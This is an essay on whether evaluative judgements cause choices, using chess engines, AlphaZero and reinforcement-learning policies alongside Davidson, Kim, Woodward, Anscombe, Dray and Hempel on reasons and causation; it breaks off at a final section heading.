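# Whether judgements of value cause actions, and how to explain the choices of learned systems

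## What it means to say that an agent chose an option because it was best

People often explain a choice by saying that the chosen option was the best one available. When a chess program moves its rook and a spectator asks why, someone might answer that it was the best move. Philosophers have long argued over what such an explanation means when it is about a person, and especially over whether it gives a cause of the act. The argument now extends to AI systems that learn from reward, a number that a training process assigns to what a system does. A chess program is a good first example because the answer about the rook can mean three different things, and one can check each of them separately.

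On the merit reading, the rook move was the best move in the position, regardless of what happened inside the program. On the score reading, the program scored every legal move, and the rook move got the highest score. On the training reading, the program plays moves like this one because its makers trained it by rewarding it for winning. All three are usually true at once of a strong program, which is probably why people switch between them without noticing.

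### Where the readings come apart

The merit of a chess move has an exact definition. With perfect play on both sides, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A move is best if no other legal move secures a better result for the player who makes it, and several moves can tie. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) applies this standard to human games using tablebases, which list the true result of every position with only a few pieces left. A program can play those positions perfectly by looking up the results in a tablebase. An ordinary chess engine plays strong moves in any position, but usually without a guarantee that they are best.

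A move can be good even when neither a score nor training led to it. A program that picks legal moves at random will occasionally play the only winning move. Something similar may have happened in 1997, in the first game of the rematch between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of the machine's designers has said that a glitch kept Deep Blue from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it played a random one, which Kasparov mistook for deep strategy. The move is usually identified as Deep Blue's 44th, a rook move, and Kasparov won the game one move later. If Deep Blue's position was already lost, every legal move led to the same result, so the random move tied for best even though no score had selected it.

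The score reading can also be true on its own. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained neural networks to predict these scores, using about 15 billion scored moves. To play, the network scores every legal move and the program makes the one with the highest score. Nobody rewarded the network for winning games; it learned to reproduce Stockfish's estimates. The largest version plays at grandmaster level in fast games against people and solves 95.4 per cent of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles. In each of the others, it departed from the solution at some point by making the move it had scored highest. If the published solutions are right and no other move is as good, those moves had the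 highest scores but were not the best.

AlphaZero, the program introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), is the useful case for the training reading. It learned by playing against itself, with no chess knowledge except the rules, and then lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Its neural network has two outputs: a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value estimate of how good a position is. The full program combines both with a search through possible continuations, but it can also play using either output alone. With only the policy, it chooses a move using the probabilities. With only the value estimate, it tries each legal move and compares the resulting positions.

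When Ruoss and colleagues ran both versions on their puzzles, the policy alone solved 56.1 per cent and the value estimate alone solved 82.0 per cent. So on at least a quarter of the puzzles, the value estimate found the whole solution and the policy did not. Where the policy first went wrong in such a puzzle, it played a move that was neither the solution nor the move that AlphaZero's own value estimate ranked highest. Of the three readings of "because it was best", only the one about training is left to explain that mistake.

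A move probability can be called a score, since it ranks moves by how likely the program is to play them. Whether that ranking is also a judgement that one move is better than another is part of the dispute. Strong programs, too, can play without a separate value estimate. Leela Chess Zero is an open project modelled on AlphaZero. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one of its networks, which reaches grandmaster strength using its policy alone. The network won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, with a single pass through the network for each move.

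Rewarding a system for winning does not ensure that it chooses moves on their merits, and the plainest evidence comes from a much simpler game. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary and added column by column without carrying, the player to move loses against best play exactly when every column comes to zero. Heaps of 1, 2 and 4 give 001, 010 and 100, which add to 111, so the player to move can win by taking one counter from the largest heap, leaving 1, 2 and 3, which add to 000. The rule is simple enough for a child to learn. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim by self-play and found that on larger boards, although it had been rewarded for winning throughout training, its policy often gave no useful guidance and its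 value estimates were no better than guesses.

A long search does not always correct a bad estimate either. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle containing a forced checkmate that Leela failed to find after examining 60 million positions. The move it scored highest had an estimated 5.9 per cent chance of winning.

### Judgements, desires and reasons

An "evaluative judgement" here is an agent's ranking of its options as better or worse, whether the agent holds it as a belief, a feeling or a stored number. The term covers judgements as thin as the number a chess program attaches to a move and as rich as a person's considered view that she ought to change jobs. This definition leaves open whether the richer words people use to describe one another also apply to a stored number.

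A belief is a state whose function is to represent how things are. On a common account, which PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* summarises, a desire's function is instead to bring the world into line with the desire. A belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, but an unfulfilled desire is not mistaken in that way.

Philosophers disagree about what more there is to a desire. On the most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Nora desires tea if, other things equal, she will do what she thinks will get her tea. Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. He has the disposition but no desire to double-fault.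 Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, or to the desired thing seeming good. Timothy Schroeder, drawing on neuroscience, argues that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning.

Whether a machine has desires can depend on which theory of desire is right. On the pleasure theory, a chess program that feels nothing has no desires. On Schroeder's theory, a network is at least a candidate for having desires during training. It seems a weaker candidate after its makers freeze its weights, because nothing it represents drives learning any more.

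Desiring an option and judging it best also seem to be different states. Graham Oddie, who thinks that desires present their objects as good, grants that a person can believe an action is best without wanting to do it. He sees a tension in this but no contradiction.

A motive, such as jealousy or greed, is a state that moves someone to act without being a consideration that the person weighs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses Othello to show how motives differ from reasons. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, and there is none for the killing. Othello's motivating reason, which is what he takes to count in favour of killing her, is her supposed infidelity. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing. His jealousy also explains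 it, though he never reasons "I am jealous, therefore I should kill her".

Sometimes the same fact both justifies an action and explains it. A government may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce childhood obesity, and that may also justify the tax. But if ministers introduced the same tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, the reduction in obesity may still justify the tax, but their financial interest explains it.

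The merit reading of the rook move offers a justification, since a move's winning by force is an excellent reason to play it. The score reading and the training reading offer explanations, which can be true even of terrible moves. It is harder to say whether a move's merit can also help explain why someone played it. Many philosophers hold that something that is not the case cannot explain anything. Desdemona was faithful, so on this view her infidelity cannot explain why Othello killed her. Likewise, a blunder is not the best move, so its being best cannot explain why someone played it. Being best may still explain a good move. Donald Davidson made causalism the standard view, which holds that an agent's reasons explain an act only if having those reasons caused it. Its defenders explain both good moves and blunders mainly by the agent's states of mind.

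### The intervention test

To ask whether a judgement caused a choice, we need a test for causes. The simplest idea is that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. The difficulty is specifying the right way. A barometer falls when a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock's version of the idea, in which the right kind of change is an intervention.

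An intervention on C to test whether C affects E must meet four conditions. It must control C completely, so that C's usual causes no longer set it. It must not affect E by any route that bypasses C. A drug trial breaks this condition if the act of handing out pills cheers the patients up. The intervention must also not come from something that affects E by another route, and it must leave E's other causes as they were. If E changes under such an intervention, C is a cause of E. Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes intervening from observing. The probability of a storm given that the barometer reads low, $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low})$, is high, but the probability given that someone has set it low, $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low}))$, is whatever it would have been without the intervention.

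We can apply this to the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores. Suppose it gives the rook move a 62 per cent chance of winning, a bishop move 58 per cent, and every other move less. After the network has produced these numbers, but before the program compares them, an engineer overwrites the 62 with 50. The board, the network and every other score stay the same. The program now plays the bishop move, so the stored score was a cause of the rook move. We hardly need to run the experiment to know this, because the program's rule is to play the move with the highest score.

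The result would be different for AlphaZero playing on its policy alone. Overwriting its value estimate would change nothing, because the program doesn't use that estimate to pick its move. The estimate might agree with the move nearly every time without causing it. In Leela, as *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) notes, the policy and the value estimate share the main body of the network, so they have a common source. This also makes it harder to intervene on the value alone. An engineer who changes the shared part to alter "the value" may also alter something that the policy uses for other purposes. The move might then change by a route that bypasses the value, so the engineer couldn't tell from the test whether the value had caused the move.

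### Reward, return, action value, policy and critic

Much of the argument about trained systems uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). One small example is enough to introduce the terms.

A delivery robot stands at a fork in the road. If it turns left it drops off a small parcel at once, and the training process records a reward of 2. If it turns right it earns nothing at first. At the end of the road a customer is at home half the time, and then the robot delivers a large parcel for a reward of 10; otherwise it gets 0. The return of a trip is all the reward collected on it, so a left turn has a return of 2 and a right turn a return of 10 or 0. (Many systems count later rewards for somewhat less, which makes no difference here.)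 The action value of a turn is the return to expect from it:

$$Q(\text{left}) = 2, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5.$$

Going left has the higher immediate reward, but going right has the higher action value. *Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction between reward, which indicates what is desirable in the short term, and value, which indicates what is desirable in the long term.

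A policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Before training, the robot's policy might turn left half the time and right half the time, for an average return of 3.5. A critic is a network that learns to estimate that average during training. Compared with this estimate, a left turn brings 1.5 less than expected, and a right turn brings, on average, 1.5 more. Policy-gradient training makes actions more probable when more reward than expected follows them, so after enough trips the robot turns right almost every time. Its makers can then delete the critic, and the robot will go on turning right.

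A different design would store the two action values, 2 and 5, and have the robot take the turn with the larger value. Someone watching the two robots could not tell them apart. Both were trained on reward, and both turn right, which is the better turn. But the second robot is the only one in which we know of a stored number that could be changed to make it turn left. Training might have produced something in the first robot's policy that plays the same role, or it might have produced a habit of turning right at forks. Knowing the training method is not enough to tell which.

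Can an agent's judgement that an option is best cause it to choose that option, or does the judgement only justify the choice, accompany it, or come afterwards? And when a trained system picks the better option, what explains the choice: the option's merit, a score inside the system, or the history of reward that shaped the system?

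## The view that judgements are causes of actions

In 1963 many philosophers were convinced that a person's reasons could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not give Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes their position as the view that explaining an act by a reason means showing how the act fits into a larger pattern of rational behaviour. They thought that a causal explanation required a law of nature and that an explanation by reasons did not. Davidson attacked this consensus and defended causalism the same year in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", later collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

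### Having a reason and acting for it

Davidson calls an agent's basic reason for an act the "primary reason". It consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. People usually mention only one of the two. If a sailor says she is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing, she doesn't need to add that she wants to stop it.

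A primary reason explains an act only under some descriptions. Suppose that when the man flips the switch, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. On Davidson's view, he has done one thing, which we can describe in several ways. His wanting light explains why he flipped the switch, but it gives him no reason to alert the prowler.

Davidson counts moral principles, social conventions and passing fancies as favourable attitudes. They need not be judgements that the act is best, or even good. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. So Davidson's causalism covers more than evaluative judgements. He later reconciled it with akrasia, or acting against one's best judgement, by denying that the reason with the most causal force must be the one the agent thinks best.

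Davidson's main argument for causalism is a challenge to explain the difference between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason. A man may exercise, want to lose weight, and think exercise will help, yet go to the gym only for the company. He has a reason to exercise, but it is not why he exercises. Something must be added to get from "he exercised and he had this reason" to "he exercised because he had this reason", and Davidson proposes that the reason caused the exercise.

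People can also be wrong about which of their reasons they acted for. Davidson imagines someone who wants both to spare Charles pain and to get him out of the way, and who poisons him. The poisoner may sincerely say the motive was to spare him pain, and be mistaken. If acting for a reason only required having the reason and doing the act, it is hard to see what the poisoner would be mistaken about.

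Davidson's opponents had an account of how reasons explain actions. A. I. Melden, one of the best known, discusses a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. When we learn of the driver's intention, we can redescribe raising his arm as signalling, which makes sense as part of the practice of driving. Davidson agrees that reasons let us redescribe actions, but he points out that we can also redescribe something by its cause, as when we call an injury a burn. Nor does fitting the action into the practice of driving settle why the driver raised his arm. He may be nearing a turn, know that he ought to signal and know how, yet raise his arm to wave to a friend.

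This does not prove that reasons are causes. Davidson himself says that, failing a satisfactory alternative, the best argument for his scheme is that it alone promises to explain the connection between reasons and acts. Another satisfactory account of the "because" would therefore answer his argument. Carl Ginet, for example, holds that the intention accompanying an act determines which reason the agent acted for, whether or not the intention caused the act. This explains the case of the man at the gym if his only intention is to see his friends. It seems to explain the poisoner's case less well, because she could have both intentions while only one of them moves her to act.

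### Whether a reason is distinct enough to be a cause

Melden's best-known objection was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a reason is not logically distinct from the act it explains. Several other philosophers of the time gave versions of this "logical connection argument". On one version, giving the reason merely redescribes the act, so there is only one event and no separate effect. Davidson replies that wanting to turn on the light plainly differs from flipping the switch, and that mentioning the want when we describe the flipping does not make them the same thing.

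A more interesting version relies on meaning. It holds that wanting to turn on the light partly consists in being ready to turn it on, so the link between the want and the act is logical rather than causal. Davidson answers that causation holds between events however we describe them, while logical connections hold between descriptions. Suppose that A caused B. We can then truly describe A as "the cause of B" and say that the cause of B caused B. That sentence is true by logic, but A still caused B.

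Davidson also thinks that wants are less closely connected to acts than the argument assumes. Calling a lump of sugar soluble means that it dissolves in water, so "it dissolved because it was soluble" explains little, though it does explain something. Wants explain more because they are also evident in a person's feelings and other acts.

Davidson's reply still leaves us without a way to tell when two things are too closely linked for one to cause the other. Saying hello loudly, for example, doesn't cause saying hello. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward proposes a test he calls independent fixability. It must be logically and conceptually possible to set each of the two to any of its values, whatever the value of the other. Saying hello loudly and saying hello fail this test, since nobody can do the first without the second. Wanting a beer and drinking one pass, since a person can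 want a beer and abstain, or drink one out of politeness. Woodward adds that if the concept of drinking a beer implied that the drinker wanted it, the want would not be a cause of the drinking.

The stored score that the engineer overwrote in the previous section passes Woodward's test, because the meaning of "score" does not rule out a program that stores 62 for the rook move and plays the bishop. But suppose an observer says that a program "judges best" whatever move it plays. The program then cannot judge one move best and play another, so on Woodward's test the judgement cannot be a cause of the move. Anyone who defines a system's preferences solely by its choices therefore cannot also say that the preferences cause the choices.

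### Causes that work in the wrong way

In a footnote to the 1963 essay, Davidson hoped for a full statement of what makes an act intentional. Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", he had given up that hope. His example is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. He has a primary reason for letting go, and that reason caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally.

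Philosophers call cases like this deviant causal chains. In some of them, the deviation occurs outside the agent. In an example from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that an agent brings about a result intentionally only if events follow, at least roughly, the course the agent had reasoned out. The gunman reasoned that the bullet would hit the victim, but it missed, so he did not kill him intentionally.

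Davidson was unsure whether Armstrong's remedy works even for the pigs, and he thought the climber a worse problem, because there the causal chain goes wrong inside the agent. We could require that the want and the belief first make the climber want to loosen his hold, but that new want might unnerve him too. To rule this out, we would have to require that these states cause the act through practical reasoning, and how reasoning leads to action is what we were trying to explain.

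Paul Churchland proposed a law that, roughly, people who want something do whatever they believe is the best way to get it, if they know how, are able to, and have no overriding want. Davidson objects that someone can meet all these conditions but never connect the want with the belief, and so not act.

Bill Brewer points out that the climber's want and belief cause her hand to open, but the fact that they are *reasons* for opening it makes no causal difference. Any sufficiently alarming thought might have done the same. This explains what has gone wrong, but a full theory would also need to explain how the fact that one thing is a reason for another can make a causal difference.

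Others think no general condition is needed. *On deviant causal chains* takes that view in its subtitle, "no need for a general criterion". Browne (2018) draws on Wittgenstein to reach a similar position in *Acting for a Reason*. He describes two people at a crossroads with a signpost pointing left. The first follows the sign. The second has never come across signposts, but looks at the plank with its tapered end and finds that it makes him decide to turn left. The sign prompts both people, and the first may follow it with no more thought than the second. Browne doubts that any single extra ingredient separates acting for a reason from what the second person does, and he thinks we explain what acting for a reason is by pointing to examples. He also argues that most philosophers have misread Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, and that neither was committed to denying that reasons can be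 causes.

None of these cases shows that an agent can act for a reason that does not cause the act. The climber's reason did cause his hand to open, so his case is a counterexample only to the claim that causation is enough for acting for a reason. Causalists can still defend causation as necessary, but they have no agreed account of what else is required.

### The exclusion argument

Another objection to Davidson's view comes from H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré, who held that causal explanations imply generalisations, whereas "he did it because she threatened him" does not imply that he would do it again. Davidson answers that we can be sure that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. A causal claim requires only that some law covers the two events under some description. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a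 catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, the law that covers them will not mention page numbers. Likewise, the laws that cover reasons and acts may be neurological, chemical or physical.

The newspaper example also points to a weakness in the answer. The event on page 5 did cause the catastrophe, but its being on page 5 had nothing to do with it. Perhaps being a judgement is like being on page 5: a true description of a brain event that has effects only because of its physical features. Jaegwon Kim turned this kind of worry into the exclusion argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* lists among the main problems for the idea that minds affect bodies. Suppose that Nora judges tea better than coffee and reaches for the teapot. The argument then runs:

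1. Judging tea better is not the same property as any physical state of Nora's brain, although it depends on one: she could not have judged differently unless her brain had been different in some way.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is enough to bring it about. Nora's reach is a physical event, and the state of her brain was enough to bring it about.
3. No event has two separate causes that are each enough, except in coincidences such as two bullets striking a victim at once.
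4. Nora's reach was not a coincidence of that sort.
5. So the state of her brain caused the reach, and her judging tea better did not.

The conclusion is a form of epiphenomenalism, the view that mental properties have no effects. In a 1991 passage quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2*, Kim defends the third step by saying that otherwise we would have to treat ordinary acts as having one sufficient cause too many, "which seems absurd". One way to avoid this conclusion is to deny the first step and identify the judgement with the brain state, so that the judgement causes whatever the brain state causes. That is harder for functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, whether the system is made of neurons or transistors. Beakley says in *Kim on Causal Exclusion* that Kim has pressed the charge of epiphenomenalism against functionalists more often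 and more thoroughly than anyone, but considers arguments of this type inconclusive at best and incoherent at worst.

### A score with several voltage patterns

We can test the exclusion argument on an imaginary chess computer simple enough to leave no doubt about the facts. It stores the score of each move in a separate register of seven cells, which stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The score is the sum of the numbers whose cells read 1, so 62 is 0111110. A cell reads 1 if its voltage is above half a volt and 0 if it is below, so many different patterns of voltage store the same score. As in the earlier example, the computer plays the move with the highest score, and the bishop move has 58. The engineer changes only the register for the rook move.

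| What the engineer does | Voltages in the rook move's register | Score | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 62 | Rook |
| Swaps the voltages but keeps the score | 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.2, 0.9, 0.0 | 62 | Rook |
| Lowers the score a little | 0.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 60 | Rook |
| Lowers the score below the bishop's | 0.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 1.0, 0.1 | 50 | Bishop |

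The exclusion argument seems to apply here as well as it does to Nora. The score is not identical to any one voltage pattern, and the pattern in the register, with the rest of the circuit, was enough to produce the rook move. If the argument is sound, the score had no effect on the move. Yet the engineer can change the move by changing the score enough, but not by swapping one pattern for another with the same score.

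Stephen Yablo's reply to Kim fits this result. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) describes his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets, who pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo says that the target's redness caused the peck. He thinks its being scarlet is too specific to be the cause, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. On this view, causes should be proportional to their effects, so the score would be the cause of the system's choice and the exact voltages would be too specific.

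If we apply the proportionality requirement strictly, though, the score of 62 is also too specific, since a score of 60 would have produced the same move. The proportional cause is that the rook move scored higher than the bishop move, so the machine ranked it first. An evaluative judgement is just such a ranking, so causalists should welcome this result. But it seems strange to deny that the number 62 caused the move when the machine used that number to make the comparison. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that Yablo's account faces counterexamples in which a mental cause is out of proportion to its effect, and that any account on which mental states compete with their physical bases faces similar ones.

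Yablo also needs mental states to be related to brain states as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* denies that they are, partly on the ground that a specific property cannot fall under more than one general property in the way scarlet falls under red. The register shows why this might be a problem. In standard ASCII, 0111110 stands for the greater-than sign, so the same voltages can store a score in one machine and a greater-than sign in another, whereas scarlet is always a shade of red.

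Woodward replies without using the comparison with colours. He argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) that a property can be a cause even though it depends on a physical property with which it is not identical. *Downward Causation and Levels* gives the conditions for the score to be a cause of the move. Changing the score must change the move, and all or nearly all ways of storing a given score must have the same effect on the move. Once the score is fixed, the exact voltages then make no further difference. The register meets these conditions, but a faulty register would not if a score of 62 led to the rook move when the voltages were high and to the bishop move when they were low.

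Woodward says that we lose nothing by explaining the move by the score, but he does not say that an explanation by the voltages would be false or worse. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014), he distinguishes his view from that of Peter Menzies and Christian List, who also defend mental causes against Kim but give proportionality a different place in their account of causation. Details that are irrelevant to one effect can matter to another. For example, the engineer would need the voltages as well as the score to explain how much heat the register gives off.

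His main example of such a cause comes from nerve cells. Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage across a cell's whole membrane at chosen levels, and measured how the channels in the membrane responded. The responses matched their model, which uses the overall voltage and ignores how the charges are arranged along the membrane. The model therefore implies that the arrangement does not affect the shape of the nerve impulse. Whether such details matter is an empirical question, for judgements as well as for nerve cells. If two brain states both realise Nora's preference for tea but lead her to do different things, the preference fails Woodward's condition.

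One technical objection is that, strictly speaking, no one can intervene on the score. An intervention is supposed to affect the outcome only through the variable under test, but the engineer cannot lower the score from 62 to 50 without changing the voltages, and the voltages affect the move. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, reports his earlier argument that interventionism therefore conflicts with the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. He adds that others have since revised interventionism to remove the conflict. Gebharter (2024) notes that the objection assumes the dependence is strict, meaning that no mental difference ever occurs without a physical one. In the register, the score's dependence on the voltages is strict by design.

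The revised test seems the right one for this machine. It makes no sense to ask how changing the score would affect the move if its voltages were held fixed, because no one can set the register to 50 and leave it in a pattern that stores 62. By Woodward's standard of independent fixability, the score and its voltages are not separate causes that could compete. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that interventionism is the way to answer Kim, but he thinks that Woodward, Menzies and List focus too much on how many ways a mental state can be realised. He has a point, because if each score had exactly one voltage pattern, the engineer could not perform the swap, but it would be odd to conclude that the score had stopped affecting the move.

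Kim's defenders can accept everything in the table and still resist the conclusion. They can argue that a cause must *produce* its effect, not merely make a difference to it, and that only the voltages produced this one. The dispute is then about what causation is, and no experiment on the register will settle it. But the same argument would imply that temperature and membrane voltage have no effects, since both depend on finer physical detail in the same way.

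### The climber inside the machine

Even if a score can be a cause, it can cause a move in the wrong way. Suppose any rook score above 60 in a damaged computer overheats the circuit that compares scores, and the overheated circuit always outputs the rook move. The score of 62 causes the rook move. If the engineer lowers it to 50, the circuit stays cool and the computer plays the bishop move, as the undamaged computer does. So the test that showed the score to be a cause gives the same result for both computers.

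The engineer can tell the two machines apart by changing the score of another move. If she leaves the rook move at 62 and raises the bishop move to 70, the sound machine plays the bishop and the damaged one still plays the rook, because only the sound machine's choice depends on how it ranks the moves. A similar test may apply to the climber. If he had believed that letting go would drag him down too, he would probably have held on if he was acting on his reasons, but might have dropped the rope anyway if he was unnerved.

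This suggests that an act done for a reason should vary with the agent's other reasons as well as with the one that prompted it. That is probably too simple as a definition. People who act for a reason sometimes ignore other considerations they would admit are stronger, and someone could design a fault that happened to match the ranking in every case the engineer tried. Causalists would have to say how much sensitivity to other reasons is enough, and why a mechanism that had it by accident would not count.

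## The view that the merits of the act explain it

Causalists start from a state of mind and then have to say how that state must lead to an act for the agent to count as acting for a reason. A rival tradition starts from what counted in favour of the act. A cook asked why she took the pan off the heat will say that the eggs were ready, without mentioning her state of mind. On the rival view her answer is complete, because it gives the feature of the situation that made taking the pan off the right thing to do.

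### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the most influential book in this tradition, proposes that intentional acts are those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. In her best-known example, a man is pumping water into the tank that supplies a house, knowing that the water is poisoned. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the tank, and he is filling the tank to kill the people in the house, who run a murderous government. Each answer gives the point of what he is doing as previously described, and none has to mention a mental event that preceded the movement.

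The pump also clicks in a steady rhythm. If someone asks the man why he is beating out that rhythm and he says he hadn't noticed it, he is rejecting the question, so he isn't beating out the rhythm intentionally. If he says "for no particular reason", he is still accepting the question, just as someone who answers "none" accepts the question of how much money he has in his pocket.

The man can say what he is doing, and why, without watching himself to find out. Anscombe calls this knowledge without observation, and shows how unusual it is by imagining a shopper with a list, followed by a detective who writes down what he buys. If either list doesn't match the basket, the detective's mistake is in his list, while the shopper's is in what he bought. On this account, knowing what one is doing is not like keeping an accurate record of one's own movements. Browne likewise thinks explanations by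 reasons must reflect the understanding from which the agent acted. An account of nerves and muscles could predict every stroke of the pump without including that understanding.

Davidson doubted that agents always have such knowledge. A man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether he is making ten, but if he succeeds, he has done it intentionally. Knowledge without observation also does not show that reasons are not causes. Anscombe describes someone who knocks over a cup because a face at the window made her jump. The person knows at once what made her jump, and it was a cause, not a reason. Anscombe also did not think the distinction was always sharp. When a guest hangs up his hat because his host tells him to, she saw little point in insisting that the host's words are a reason and not a cause, or the reverse.

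Her account shows that we can make sense of an act without first finding out what caused it. It is a weaker answer to Davidson's challenge, because an agent can have an intelligible reason for an act but do it for a different one.

### Dray on the thing to have done

In the same year William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History*, made a related case about how historians explain what people did. Dray attacked the covering-law model, on which we explain an event by showing that it follows from a general law and the circumstances. Karl Popper, who defended the model, used the example of the first partition of Poland in 1772. Popper argued that anyone who explains it by saying that Poland could not resist the combined power of Russia, Prussia and Austria is tacitly using a law that is too trivial to state, namely that a much larger army beats a smaller one if the two are about equally well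 armed and led.

Dray's main example is Louis XIV, who withdrew military pressure from Holland in the summer of 1688 and so made it easier for William of Orange to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan thought this was Louis's worst mistake. He explained it partly by Louis's irritation with James II, but mainly by Louis's calculation that if William landed, England would fall into a long civil war and Louis could conquer Europe at leisure. According to Dray, this account explains the withdrawal by showing that it was "the thing to have done" for those reasons, rather than by showing that kings generally do it.

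Louis need not have gone through the calculation in his head. Dray says that when an agent sees what to do in a flash, we can still construct the calculation he would have gone through if he had had time, or if someone had asked him to account for himself. This is awkward for a causalist who expects a train of thought before the act, but not for one who allows that beliefs and wants can cause an act without the agent rehearsing them.

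Dray allows that some acts make sense only after the historian has supplied the agent's unusual circumstances, false beliefs, aims or principles. But the reasons must still be good ones from the agent's point of view. If Louis had said he withdrew because it was a Tuesday, a historian who reported this would have explained nothing, unless Louis also had some strange belief about Tuesdays. Dray thinks this is the truth in the old idea that historians must put themselves in their subjects' place. To understand Disraeli, a historian reads his letters, speeches and dispatches until she can see the problem as he saw it, rather than letting her imagination run free.

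By making these allowances, Dray gives up the plainest form of the merit reading. Louis's withdrawal was a blunder, so its actual merits cannot explain it. The remaining explanation is how good the withdrawal looked, given what Louis believed and wanted.

### Hempel's missing premise

Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, objected that Dray had not explained why Louis acted at all. Hempel held that an answer to "Why did this happen?" must give information that would be good grounds for believing that it did. Learning that withdrawing was appropriate for Louis gives us grounds for believing that it would have been rational for him to withdraw, but not yet for believing that he did, because people often fail to do what is appropriate.

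Hempel therefore adds a premise and changes another. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets the two patterns side by side, in an early version in which Hempel says only what a rational agent will "probably" do. Applied to Louis, they come to this:

| Dray | Hempel |
|---|---|
| Louis was in a situation of a certain kind. | Louis was in a situation of a certain kind. |
| | Louis was a rational agent at the time. |
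| In such a situation, the thing to do is to withdraw. | In such a situation, any rational agent will probably withdraw. |
| So Louis withdrew. | So Louis withdrew. |

The last premise in Dray's pattern is a norm. Hempel replaces it with a generalisation about how agents of a certain sort behave, in which "rational" describes a set of dispositions. He adds that if we doubted the explanation, we would ask whether Louis was inclined to regard withdrawing as the thing to do, not whether it really was. The answer would be just as useful if we thought his standards foolish.

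This seems right about why the act occurred, but Dray's appraisal may still be needed to describe what a rational agent is disposed to do. Taking eggs off the heat and withdrawing an army have almost nothing in common except that each was appropriate to the agent's aims and beliefs, and it would be hard to describe the disposition without a word like "appropriate". Hempel partly grants this when he says that our ideas of how people ought to reason influence the descriptive tests we choose for rationality, as they do for intelligence. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, a later reassessment of Dray, adds that historians can use generalisations without accepting the covering-law model. A historian can agree that Louis usually acted on his calculations without claiming to have deduced the withdrawal from a law.

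Hempel's second objection is that there may be no such thing as *the* thing to do. Suppose someone may draw one ball from either of two urns. The first holds platinum and lead balls and the second gold and silver ones, in unknown proportions, and she values platinum, gold, silver and lead at 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. She should choose the second urn if she wants the best worst case, since she gets at least silver, but the first if she goes by the best possible result. She can know exactly what she wants and still need a rule for choosing, and Hempel reports that every rule proposed so far violates at least one condition that seems essential to rational choice.

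### The premise in a chess program

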